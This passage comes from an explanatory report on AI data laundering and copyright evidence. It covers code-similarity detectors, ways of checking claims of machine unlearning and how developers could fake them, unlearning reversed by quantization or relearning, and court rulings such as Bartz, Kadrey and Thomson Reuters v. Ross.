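With 20 candidates, random guessing would rank the true source first 5% of the time. UniXcoder did much better, so some trace of the original survives the rewriting. But in nearly all of those cases, an independent project was at least as similar to the original. Some specialised tools for finding copied code did better on particular measures, but they could process only part of the benchmark, so their results aren't comparable.

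Detection was still unreliable when both the original and the rewrite were in Java, so translation into another programming language is not the main cause. UniXcoder's AUC rose to 0.834 in that setting, but only 9% of the true pairs scored above the band. GraphCodeBERT flagged 50% of the true pairs, but also 24.3% of the pairs with no common source. If 10 of 100 suspected Java programs were rewrites, GraphCodeBERT would correctly flag about 5 and wrongly flag about 22.

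Much of the remaining similarity was probably of no legal use either. Hu and colleagues found that a median of 53% of the overlap in words came from vocabulary in the specification, meaning the terms a program needs to behave as required. The filtering step in *Altai* would presumably remove most of this overlap before a court compared the programs.

In 20 cases, Hu and colleagues removed the real source from the list of candidate projects, so the correct answer was to name none of them. CodeBERT still identified one of the remaining projects as the source in five of these cases, and UniXcoder did so in two. In a real dispute, an investigator's list may well omit the original.

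The reliability of a reference band depends on the independent projects used to build it. With four projects, an innocent suspect of the same kind would have a 20% chance of exceeding the band. Lowering that chance to 5% takes 19 projects, and lowering it to 1% takes 99, but few programs have that many independent rivals. Hu and colleagues screened their projects for independence but do not claim that a court would agree with the screening.

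A score below the band does not clear the suspect, as suspect B shows. The benchmark tests only detectors that read the finished code, and most of its rewrites came from one agent using GPT-5.6-Sol, though rewrites by two other models also tended to evade the detectors. Somebody may build a better detector, but it will have to pick out choices that are specific to one author rather than to the task.

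Moumoula and colleagues conclude that, for now, evidence about how somebody made a program is worth more than evidence about the program itself. In their study, only prompts, logs and the contents of the workspace could show whether the agent had access to the original. But the accused developer keeps these records and, as with similarity scores, could run an agent several times and publish only the transcript of the cleanest attempt. Blanchard published every session of the chardet rewrite, including those that hurt his case, which makes his records more convincing than a selection would be.

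### When the original code is secret

The chardet code was public, so anybody could compare the two versions. In October 2026, a developer named Brandon Thomas drew attention with ArtCraft, a set of free, open-source replacements for seven Adobe applications, including Photoshop. Guadamuz (2026) reports in *Recreating Adobe* that Thomas built them with help from Claude Opus 5.5, which had been available for just over two weeks. The ArtCraft project describes the programs as clean-room versions, based on public specifications and on observing how Adobe's software behaves. For example, the image editor uses Adobe's published description of the Photoshop file format.

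Guadamuz, who writes about technology law, cautions that it is not yet clear how much of the code Claude wrote or whether the clean-room claim would survive scrutiny. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that the developer had projected that the replacements would match Adobe's programs almost completely within a month, but later said that they were not "anywhere close to ready". According to the project's own plan, they are 45% ready for real work and would need an estimated 2,300 to 4,100 more hours of work by agents to fully match Adobe's programs.

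Adobe's code is secret, so outsiders can't use JPlag to compare its programs with ArtCraft's. Adobe can, because it has its own code and ArtCraft's is public. But the secrecy would make it harder for Adobe to show access than it was for Pilgrim, since neither the developer nor the model is likely to have seen Adobe's source code.

They could still have worked from the programs that Adobe sells. Decompilation software can convert a finished program back into approximate source code. This used to take months or years, and Guadamuz says that AI has made it much faster. The result lacks the original's names and comments and is unlikely to share any code with it, so a replacement built this way might also score low on a similarity test. If the dispute reached a court, Adobe would want a complete log of what the agent had opened, which would make it easy to check a clean-room claim that is otherwise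 very hard to check.

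## Checking a claim that a work has been unlearned

A developer that can no longer deny using a work may claim to have since removed it from its model. If the claim is false, the developer has hidden the use a second time, and the rights holder may stop investigating. The claim would also carry legal weight if courts adopted Mukherjee and Chang's proposal, under which verified unlearning can clear a tainted model.

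Verification is the difficult part of unlearning. European data protection law gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances, which is a common motive for research on unlearning. But Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Deletion You Can Check* that the law doesn't define how to test a trained model for what remains of the deleted data.

### What the developer is promising

Exact unlearning means retraining the model without the work. If *D* is the training data, *F* is the part to forget and A is the training procedure, exact unlearning requires

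new model ~ A(*D* without *F*)

where "~" means that the new model comes from the same probability distribution. Training has random elements, so two honest retrainings would produce different weights. The new model only has to be one that an honest retraining might have produced.

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the subject, describes a version that takes less computation. The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove a book from one of 20 shards, the developer retrains only that shard's model. This works only if the developer organised the training this way from the start.

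*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) describes retraining a large language model from scratch as infeasible, so research on these models mostly concerns approximate unlearning. The developer changes the existing weights until the model's weights or behaviour are close to those of a retrained model, which is a weaker standard than actually retraining it. A common technique is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to raise the model's loss on the work. Developers usually combine it with ordinary training on other text so that the model keeps its general ability.

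Some methods come with a proof of how close:

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[unlearned model is in *S*] / Pr[retrained model is in *S*] ≤ e^ε

for every set *S* of possible models. If ε is 0.1, neither probability is more than about 11% higher than the other. Xue and colleagues note that these proofs often assume a simpler training problem than a neural network presents, and that the calculations are expensive.

Both definitions cover only the data that the developer lists for removal. If a developer trained on lyrical rewrites of an encyclopedia, then retrained without the original articles but kept the rewrites, the new model would have learned just as much from the encyclopedia as the old one. Xue and colleagues raise the more general problem that a model can keep information from a near-duplicate after the developer deletes one copy. After data laundering, a claim of unlearning has to cover the surrogates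 too, and only the developer knows what they are.

### The available checks

A planted mark that worked before unlearning should stop working afterwards. With a backdoor mark such as the patch on pictures labelled "plane", the owner asks for the marked pictures to be removed, then counts how often the patch still triggers the answer "plane". Xue and colleagues also describe WaterDrum, which uses a secret watermark to do something similar for text. These marks also have to be in place before training.

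Membership inference and extraction need no preparation. After unlearning, they should do no better on the removed work than on works the model never saw. But a weak membership test finds little even before unlearning, and alignment can stop a model from reciting a book it has memorised. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which rephrasing a question or translating it into another language drew out supposedly forgotten information.

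The developer can also hand over a record of the retraining, which lists the weights *w* after each step, the data *d* used in that step and the update rule *g*. An auditor checks two conditions at every step *t*:

‖*w*ₜ − *g*ₜ(*w*ₜ₋₁, *d*ₜ)‖ ≤ tolerance, and *d*ₜ contains nothing from *F*

The first condition means that repeating the step produces weights close to the recorded ones. Secure hardware or a cryptographic proof can show that the computation ran as recorded, so the auditor doesn't have to repeat it.

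Finally, a trusted third party can compare the model from before and after the change. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments with honestly retrained models, the change in loss between the two versions distinguished deleted training records from those that were kept with an AUC above 0.99. A regulator or a court's expert could realistically get this level of access, but an ordinary customer could not.

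Xue and colleagues compared these approaches on seven criteria. Tests of a model's behaviour need little computation and often only black-box access, but none offers a formal guarantee, and their accuracy is unstable. Checks on the weights and training records are more reliable, but they need a lot of storage and computation, as well as access that companies rarely give.

### What a dishonest developer could leave in place

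Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, showed that a dishonest provider can keep the benefit of data it claims to have unlearned and still pass checks based on either planted marks or training records.

Testing for a planted mark shows only whether the mark still works. A model can lose the mark and keep what it learned from the ordinary data, as the distilled image classifiers did.

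A record can show that no removed item was used in any training step, but the provider can still choose which of the remaining items to use. Different items can change the weights in nearly the same way, so a provider who chooses them with the removed data in mind can push the new model towards the old one while keeping every entry in the record true.

They tested this on small image classifiers, with two kinds of dishonesty. In one, the provider really retrains but picks the data for each step in this way. In the other, the provider adapts the record of the original training, which takes far less computation. These are the results for CIFAR-10, where the score measures how well the model classifies the pictures it was supposed to forget, out of 100:

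| Model | Score on "forgotten" pictures | Chance that the planted-mark check accepts it | Record check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing removed | 100.0 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | Not applicable |
| Honest retraining | 83.6 | 0.998 | Passes |
| Dishonest retraining, two versions | 82.4 and 83.8 | 0.997 | Passes |
| Adapted record | 100.0 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Passes if the auditor tolerates small errors |

The adapted record is the more serious deception because the model still classified every "forgotten" picture correctly. But the planted mark exposed it. A record check with no tolerance for error would also expose it, and secure hardware makes such a check possible.

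Dishonest retraining passed both checks, and secure hardware would not expose it either, because it satisfies the record check exactly. But it classified the "forgotten" CIFAR-10 pictures no better than honest retraining did. The clearest sign that it kept anything came from handwritten digits, where one version scored 98.2, compared with 96.4 for honest retraining and 99.5 for the original model. Dishonest retraining also took slightly longer than honest retraining, so a provider would save no computation by cheating. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that such a model can end up near the one the full data would have produced, but their experiments don't show a model that passes both checks and keeps much of the removed data.

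Their analysis also assumes that the verifier can confirm that the model in the record is the one in use. Otherwise a developer could retrain one model for the auditor and serve customers with another. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that any proof should come with a description of the parts of the deployed system it doesn't cover. For example, a chatbot that looks things up in a stored copy of the book could still quote it after the developer had honestly retrained the model.

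Xue and colleagues divide the threats into those in a model's parameters and those in its behaviour. Weights alone can't establish which data produced them, because different datasets can lead to almost the same weights. They cite forged training steps that differed from the real ones by as little as 10⁻⁶. Behaviour is also unreliable evidence, because a developer can change a model's answers, confidence or accuracy on chosen inputs without changing what it has memorised. Since a model may pass one test and fail another, a developer can also run several and publish only the ones it passed.

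More recent results support the concern about relying on a model's behaviour to check for unlearning. In Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, models altered only to give the expected outputs passed output-based checks about 97% of the time.

### Proposed remedies

In most of these checks, the owner asks the developer to remove certain items and then tests the model on those same items. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Really Unlearned?* that a dishonest developer then knows exactly which answers to correct. They propose using influential sample pairs instead. The owner prepares "trigger" pictures that, once in the training data, cause the model to misclassify a different "reaction" picture. The owner asks the developer to remove the triggers, then tests the model on the reaction picture, which the developer has not been told about. If the model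 still misclassifies it, the triggers still affect the model.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues report that the method resisted attempts to correct the model's answers by further training and did not harm its ordinary performance. The method requires the owner to add prepared pictures before training and keep the reaction picture secret. Xue and colleagues add that the owner must upload a substantial amount of extra data that is not up for removal. An author whose novel is already in the model had no chance to add prepared material before training.

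An author who didn't mark a work before it was used for training would be better served by a verification method that needs no prior changes to the data. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Zhu and Zhou, 2024) describes a method that uses a model's weights to reconstruct training examples before and after unlearning. If examples resembling the removed ones still come out, the model has kept them. The method is meant to keep working after later fine-tuning or pruning (deleting less important weights), which can disable a planted mark. It assumes a trusted third party with access to the model, and its theory concerns classifiers, so it is unclear whether it would work on a language model with billions of weights. In the paper's experiments, some unlearning methods based on fine-tuning seemed to strengthen the influence of the examples they were supposed to remove.

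Zhou and colleagues also compare how the original and unlearned models process the same inputs at intermediate stages. They use retained data as a control, so that a general change in the model doesn't count as forgetting. Their check averaged 98.9% and 94.9% accuracy in two groups of experiments and rejected more than 99% of the models that had wrongly passed the output-based checks. The auditor needs the genuine original model for this, which the developer holds.

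Other researchers would have the developer produce the evidence. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, measure how much less probable a text has become:

gap = average over tokens of (log *p* under the original model − log *p* under the unlearned model)

A large gap on the removed texts and almost none on the others is meant to show that the deletion happened. In a test of eleven unlearning methods for language models, none provided this evidence while also forgetting thoroughly, preserving the model's ability and resisting membership tests.

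Their solution shows the danger of letting the developer compute the evidence. It trains the model directly to widen the gap where the gap was too small. The deployed system then has the original model draft each answer, uses the gap to detect answers about the removed texts, and has the original model try again when it finds one. Customers no longer see the removed text and the evidence of deletion looks excellent, but the model that trained on the text is still running, so the system is unlearned in its answers but not in its weights.

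### When harmless training brings the text back

In language models, approximate unlearning often suppresses a text without removing it. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* by fine-tuning Llama 2 on Harry Potter material, making the model unlearn it, and then training the model a little more on harmless text. In one test, the harmless text consisted of excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. After light unlearning, the model again gave the name "Hermione Granger" in more than 70% of answers. In another test, the harmless text was general information about the main characters, written by GPT-4, and the model again produced memorised passages from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder.

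The name is weak evidence on its own, since Llama 2's training data surely already included online text about Hermione. Hu, Fu and colleagues also used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, so a model can learn about them only from the experiment. When the unlearning was light, more than 70% of the missing book titles came back there too.

In 2026, Yoon and colleagues studied what kind of further training causes this. They started with a Llama 2 model that had learned all 4,000 of TOFU's questions and answers about 200 authors, and made it unlearn ten of those authors. They then tried to recover the ten authors' full names with two kinds of text. One was other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same sentence form as the forgotten questions.

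Questions about other people restored the forgotten names better than questions about the ten authors did, with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the ten authors brought back nothing, even though they mention the author by name, while questions about other authors restored the forgotten names after only a few updates. Similarly worded sentences change the weights in much the same direction as the forgotten text would. The model seems to have mostly learned not to complete sentences of that form, and relearning the form was enough to bring the names back.

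An earlier benchmark concluded that shared subject matter was the main cause. Yoon and colleagues found that the benchmark's sets of further training text differed in size, so the model received more updates from some than from others. When they equalised the number of updates, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

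The proposed remedy is to paraphrase the text into many sentence forms before unlearning it, which made the names much harder to recover and sped up the forgetting. This would help an honest developer, but it gives a rights holder no way to tell whether the developer did it.

The result of such a test also depends on the text the tester chooses. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that indirectly related mixtures recovered little, while a mixture of forgotten and retained data recovered the most. A rights holder who picks an ineffective mixture would conclude the work was gone.

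### When compression brings the text back

Companies often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Quantization does this by rounding each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this can undo unlearning without further training.

They used a benchmark in which a model that has learned the Harry Potter novels must forget them. The test gives the model the start of a passage and scores, out of 100, how closely its continuation matches the book. Each of the four unlearning methods below combines either gradient ascent or a gentler variant called NPO with one of two ways of preserving the model's other abilities.

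| Model | Uncompressed | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on retained text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, held close to the original on retained text | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, with training on retained text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, held close to the original on retained text | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

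A later comparison in the paper gives somewhat higher uncompressed scores for three of the four methods, but the same 4-bit scores. Models unlearned with methods that try to preserve their abilities retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average, and 83% after 4-bit compression. The retrained model's score barely changed, so compression alone doesn't produce the text.

The cause is rounding. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. Four-bit compression then stores each weight as a multiple of 25, and 8-bit compression as a multiple of about 1.56. If unlearning moves a weight from 10 to 6, both values round to 0 in the 4-bit version, and the change disappears. In the 8-bit version they round to about 9.4 and 6.3, so most of the change survives. Developers keep the changes small to avoid damaging the model, and commonly use a learning rate at least ten times lower than in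 ordinary training. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried making larger changes to only the parts of the model most involved with the novels. With the second method in the table, this cut the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4, but the model's score on related material it was supposed to keep also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5.

Some newer methods do better. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested a model that had unlearned facts about five topics, then retrained it on two of them. After 1,000 steps, it answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three. Compression to 8 or 4 bits did not restore any of the unlearned facts. The test covered short facts, so it doesn't show whether the method would also suppress long passages of a memorised novel.

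An auditor should test the version of the model that customers use. If a developer passes an audit with the uncompressed model and then deploys a 4-bit version, the unlearned text can return without anyone intending it. When the weights are public, a rights holder can compress the model and check for the text independently.

### When a test finds nothing

Gulati and Wunder show that a membership score can easily mislead. They fine-tuned small language models on 1,000 texts, then retrained them without 200 of the texts. On the retrained models, a membership test comparing those 200 with other unused texts should score about 0.5. On abstracts of research papers, it scored 0.47 for both models. On book excerpts, it scored 0.12 for one model and 0.26 for the other, which would wrongly suggest that the retrained models had used the removed books.

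The comparison excerpts came from a different population of books, so the test was partly detecting that difference. When the researchers replaced these excerpts with unused ones from the same pool, the second model's score rose from 0.26 to 0.52. They therefore recommend checking any test on a retrained model before using it to judge an unlearned one. Retraining is practical for a small fine-tuning job, but Xue and colleagues note that nobody has a retrained version to compare with when the model was trained from scratch on a large corpus.

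A score near 0.5 can also come from a badly damaged model. Gulati and Wunder tested seven strengths of gradient ascent on the paper abstracts, and four produced average scores close to chance. All four greatly weakened the model's ability to predict the texts it was supposed to keep, raising perplexity (a measure of prediction error derived from the loss) to at least 12 times its previous level. None of the approximate methods they tried removed the signal while affecting mainly the removed texts and preserving the model's abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found the same problem in relearning tests, where some models recovered little forgotten material only because their general behaviour had collapsed.

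A positive result can also mislead. The model retrained without the Harry Potter novels still scored 14.3, because a model's output can resemble the books even if it never trained on them. A model may also have learned famous passages from other websites. To refute the developer's claim, a rights holder needs a result that a model without the work would almost never produce, such as a long passage from an obscure book or a randomly chosen mark that still works.

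Suppose a test detects a retained work 30% of the time and wrongly flags a removed one 1% of the time, and a judge initially thinks the developer's claim is as likely to be true as false. If the test finds the work, the probability that the developer kept it rises from 50% to about 97%. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 41%. Finding nothing with a more sensitive test would lower it further, but testers can't be sure how sensitive a test is when the developer has prepared the model for it. Testing can therefore refute a claim of unlearning but can't confirm it.

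## Who has to prove what in court

In a civil lawsuit the rights holder has to show that copying probably happened, so a test that can't settle the question alone may still decide a close case. If the rights holder succeeds, the developer has to prove any defence. The main defence in American cases about AI training is fair use, for which judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it.

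Lemley and Cooper put the number of pending lawsuits over generative AI at more than a hundred, but courts have ruled on the evidence in only a few. In the main rulings so far, judges have relied on company records, text comparisons and model outputs, not on membership inference.

### Records and missing evidence

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, which the court decided on documents and admissions, shows how much records can prove. In June 2025 the judge held that training on books was fair use but refused to excuse the pirated copies Anthropic had kept in a permanent library. Mukherjee and Chang note that he drew on detailed evidence about the training data that emerged in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant records. That September the parties proposed a $1.5 billion settlement. The judge asked for a final list of the works it covered and questioned what documentary proof would be needed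 to include a work.

This claim against Anthropic concerned the files it had downloaded, so nobody had to show that its model had memorized a book. Rewriting the books before training would not have helped the company against this claim.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, the judge held that Meta's training was fair use, but he stressed that the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He also found that Meta's models couldn't reproduce enough of those books to matter. Later extraction results for *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff, agree with that finding. A plaintiff whose book was heavily memorised, such as *Harry Potter*, would have much stronger evidence about output.

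### A training set the judge could read

The case closest to data laundering so far is the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), which describes how the startup Ross built a legal search engine. Ross wanted to answer legal questions with passages from judges' opinions, which anyone may copy. Editors at Westlaw, a research service that Thomson Reuters owns, add short summaries of points of law, called headnotes, to those opinions.

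Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos. Each had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". LegalEase's writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. Ross trained its system on the memos to match questions with the passages that answer them. Its users saw only the opinions, not the headnotes.

The memos were rewritten copies used in training in place of the original. The court's account of the facts doesn't suggest that Ross was trying to hide its source. But Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had obtained the content through an intermediary after the company refused it a licence, according to *Third Circuit Poised to Decide ...*, a summary by the law firm Stevens & Lee.

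The memos themselves were in evidence, so nobody had to query the system. But a question and a headnote might resemble each other only because both restate the same opinion. Take an invented example:

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Opinion | "He knew of the broken stair in March and had done nothing by May." |
| Headnote | "Landlord's two-month failure to repair a known defect establishes negligence." |
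| Memo question | "Does a landlord's two-month failure to repair a known defect establish negligence?" |

The question's wording could have come from the headnote but not from the opinion. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes whose matching questions closely resembled the headnote but not the opinion. The district judge compared the texts and found that for 2,243 of these headnotes, about four in five, no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. On appeal, Ross no longer disputed that the contractor had copied headnotes or that Ross was responsible for the contractor's actions.

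This method deals with a problem most of the code detectors couldn't solve, which is separating copying from what any two programs for the same task would share. The judge could see the shared source and subtract it. The method also depends on having the surrogates, which the encyclopedia publisher in the opening example doesn't have.

### Clean outputs and fair use

The appeal depended on whether the copying was fair use. In 2025 the district judge had found that two of the four fair use factors, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market, favoured Thomson Reuters and the other two favoured Ross, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. The amount taken favoured Ross because its users never saw the headnotes.

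Ross's appeal rested on whether fair use protects internal training memos when the system produces "only non-infringing outputs", according to *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a case page on the AI copyright tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against Ross, holding that it had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and aspired to compete directly with Westlaw. No American appeals court had previously ruled on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

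Clean output is therefore not a complete defence for a launderer. Blanchard's argument from *Sony v. Connectix* now looks riskier for a commercial product meant to replace the original, at least within the Third Circuit.

The ruling's reach is uncertain. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges made a point of saying this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in pending AI suits almost immediately. Ross had pointed the court to a statement by the US Department of Justice. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence.

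Others object to protecting headnotes at all. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, a non-profit that promotes wide access to knowledge, argues that the court got the doctrine of merger wrong. Merger means that when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright protects none of them, because protecting the words would give someone control of the idea. There are few ways to state a rule of law accurately in one sentence, and Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's own language. The court nevertheless found a "creative spark" in the headnotes. If even such short summaries are protected, a close paraphrase of a factual text is more likely to contain protected expression.

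### Missing author names and licences

Laundering usually removes the author's name and the licence along with the wording. In the United States, section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act separately forbids removing or altering such details, known as copyright management information, in certain circumstances. A claimant who could use this rule might avoid arguing over how similar the two works are.

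Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, saying that the coding tools Copilot and Codex reproduced their code without attribution. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, decided on 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of injury to sue. But it held that the tools create new works that never contained the copyright information, rather than removing it from a copy of an existing work.

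The programmers also argued that a developer breaks the rule by stripping names and licences while preparing training data. The judges declined to consider this argument because the programmers had forfeited it, so the question remains open in that court. The evidence for such a claim would be the developer's own data-processing code and files. The appeal concerned whether the complaint stated a valid claim, so the judges did not weigh any evidence about what the tools had produced.

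### When the model itself is a copy

In November 2025 two European courts ruled on whether a model's weights are themselves a copy. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, the Munich Regional Court found that ChatGPT incorporated copies of song lyrics, which also appeared in its output. The first-instance ruling was open to appeal. A week earlier the English High Court had reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Lemley and Cooper write that American judges have rejected the broader claim that a model is an infringing adaptation of everything it trained on, but have not yet decided whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it.

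Lemley and Cooper predict that weights will count as a copy only if the work is easy to extract. That rule could fit both European results, since the lyrics came out of ChatGPT, whereas the English court found that Stability AI's model did not store Getty's pictures. Under this rule, the claimant has to run an extraction test, and the outcome depends a good deal on how much effort the court allows, because a model can memorise much more of a book than ordinary attempts will extract.

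A court would also have to decide whether to test the public service, where a filter may be rewriting long quotations, or the weights alone. The developer can change the result of a test on the public service by improving the filter. To test the weights, the rights holder has to get them from the developer, unless they are already public.

### When the judge cannot see the training data

The judge in the Ross case could read the training material. Ertan and colleagues designed their protocol, which has a prosecutor, an accused developer and a judge, for disputes where the judge can't. They expect more such disputes, because a developer with something to hide won't volunteer documents. They also want any method used in court to withstand manipulation by the accused, make sense to non-experts, and stay stable across different kinds of text.

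Their formal requirement, robustness to rewriting, covers only the first of these, and the membership tests they tried did not meet it.

As a legal standard, the requirement is incomplete and also too strict. A perfectly robust test could still flag innocent developers, so a court would also need evidence about false positives. The requirement is too strict because copyright doesn't protect meaning, and Ertan and colleagues themselves say that copyright claims concern protected expression. A test that ignores all differences in wording can't distinguish a rewrite of a newspaper article from a rival paper's own account of the same event. A better standard would require a test that works despite changes in wording but still responds to an author's particular choices, such as the order of a story's scenes.

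The protocol also assumes that the judge never sees the data, which is realistic in some cases. But litigation revealed the developer's records in *Bartz* and the training memos in Ross's case. The robustness requirement matters most where discovery fails, for example because the developer deleted the originals before anyone could foresee a lawsuit.

### A presumption against derived models

Mukherjee and Chang instead propose making some developers in those cases prove that their models are clean. A court must first have ruled that training an earlier model infringed copyright and was not fair use. The claimant must then produce initial evidence that the accused model is "principally derived" from the earlier one.

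A developer's model would meet that description if the developer started from the earlier model's weights, merged them into its own, distilled the earlier model, or took a material share of its training data from the earlier model's outputs. If a model has separate components, the presumption would apply only to those built in one of these ways. It would not ordinarily apply to someone who fine-tunes a lawfully trained model on their own company's documents.

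Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing some evidence from the burden of persuasion, which decides who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. A presumption in an American federal court normally shifts only the burden of production. Mukherjee and Chang would shift both, citing patent law as a precedent. When a patent covers a manufacturing process, the patent holder often can't see inside the rival's factory. Once the holder has made a threshold showing, American law requires the rival to prove that it used some other process.

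A developer could rebut the presumption in two ways:

- **An independent history.** The developer produces records such as fingerprinted lists of every training dataset, licences for third-party data, and the sequence of saved versions of the model.
- **A cure.** The developer retrains the model on clean data, or removes the earlier model's influence by unlearning that independent auditors can verify. Rewording the earlier model's outputs would not count.

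The second option is much weaker than it sounds if the developer relies on unlearning, because tests can disprove a claim that the model has unlearned something but can't confirm it.

If the developer failed to rebut the presumption, the court could order it to disable the affected component, pay a continuing royalty, or keep the model off the market for as long as lawful development would have taken. The court would order the model destroyed only in exceptional cases, though the *New York Times* has asked for this in its suit against Microsoft and OpenAI.

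The proposal has practical gaps. It needs a ruling against the first model, which a developer can avoid by settling, as Anthropic sought to do in *Bartz*. Ross lost, but it has gone out of business, and its search engine did not generate text that could train a successor. A judgment also binds only the losing developer and parties closely connected to it, so an unrelated party that distilled its model could presumably dispute the ruling from the beginning. The claimant still has to show that the second model was derived from the first before any burden shifts. The distillation tests that might help are unreliable without the teacher's reasoning and have barely been tested against rewriting.

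Mukherjee and Chang also address the objections that keeping detailed records is expensive and that large companies can absorb the expense more easily than small ones. They reply that a small developer could replace a single component instead of rebuilding a whole model, that certified clean datasets would lower the cost, and that the present uncertainty may deter small companies more than a clear rule would.

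Shifting the burden of proof to the developer is hardest to justify when the developer is a two-person company that builds on somebody else's open model. The argument for the shift is that the developer holds the records, but this company doesn't have them and can't make the original developer hand them over before a lawsuit starts. The presumption could in effect make it liable for another firm's conduct. Courts could limit the harm by reducing damages for innocent infringers, as Mukherjee and Chang suggest, but the company might still lose its product.

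The other objection is that the rule would penalise lawful learning. The presumption would apply even to a model that took only arithmetic, or facts that anyone may use, from a tainted predecessor. Mukherjee and Chang accept that a new and worthwhile purpose at the end of the chain could not cure an infringement at its start, because otherwise anyone could launder a work by adding one respectable step. Whether preventing laundering justifies penalising some lawful learning depends on how common laundering through chains of models is, which nobody has measured.

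### Users who copy without knowing it

A user can also receive a protected passage without asking for it, perhaps in a short story she asked a model to draft. American copyright law generally doesn't require intent, so publishing the story might make her liable even if she has never heard of the original. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, tries to distinguish this user from one who causes the copying.

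The definition borrows from clean-room engineering. It uses a hypothetical second model, trained in the same way on the same data, but without a particular copyrighted novel and everything derived from it. A user is "β-blameless" if, doing exactly what she did before with this second model, she would have at most a β chance of producing something substantially similar to the novel, and the same holds for every other protected work. Someone who pastes in a chapter and asks for a copy is not blameless, because the second model would produce one too.

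A training procedure is then (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has a chance of at most κ of copying any protected work with the real model. Cohen proves that a developer can achieve this by combining two precautions. One is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single item can change the probability of any result by more than a factor of about e^ε. The other is a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item derives from any given copyrighted work. If the data draws on *N* copyrighted works, the guarantee is roughly

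κ ≈ e^ε × *N* × β

With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, e^ε × *N* is about 30 million. A person writing a wedding speech who accepts a 10% risk of copying would need a β of about 3 in a billion. (Cohen's example puts it at about one in a million, which is looser than the formula allows.) Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, so with a dataset this large the guarantee is of little use even for a wedding speech. It improves with smaller datasets, and Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible, though expensive. He calls it hopeless for pre-training a large model.

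Cohen concedes that nobody, including the user, can check whether a particular user was blameless. He therefore suggests a simpler rule, under which the model's provider pays for the infringement if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts for each side could examine the data and testify.

Surrogates would complicate that examination. A developer who trained on a novel and five close rewrites has used the novel six times, but a search for duplicate text would find it only once. Under Cohen's definition, the rewrites count if they derive from the novel in the copyright sense, so an expert would have to read them or find the instructions that produced them.

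### Where the proof can come from

All these proposals depend on records that the accused developer holds, and a rights holder can obtain them in two main ways. One is through laws that require public disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data, but the summary may be a narrative that lists the main sources without naming individual books. A developer that trained on rewrites might describe them as synthetic data. Mukherjee and Chang note that the U.S. Copyright Office has stressed the importance of recording where data came from but stopped short of recommending a legal duty.

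The other is discovery, which can reach the files themselves. Mukherjee and Chang suggest two stages. The developer would first give its dataset lists, licences and model history to the other side's outside lawyers and experts only. If those records didn't settle the matter, a neutral expert would test the model under seal and report the conclusions without revealing the weights. American judges have already ordered this kind of neutral inspection in software disputes.

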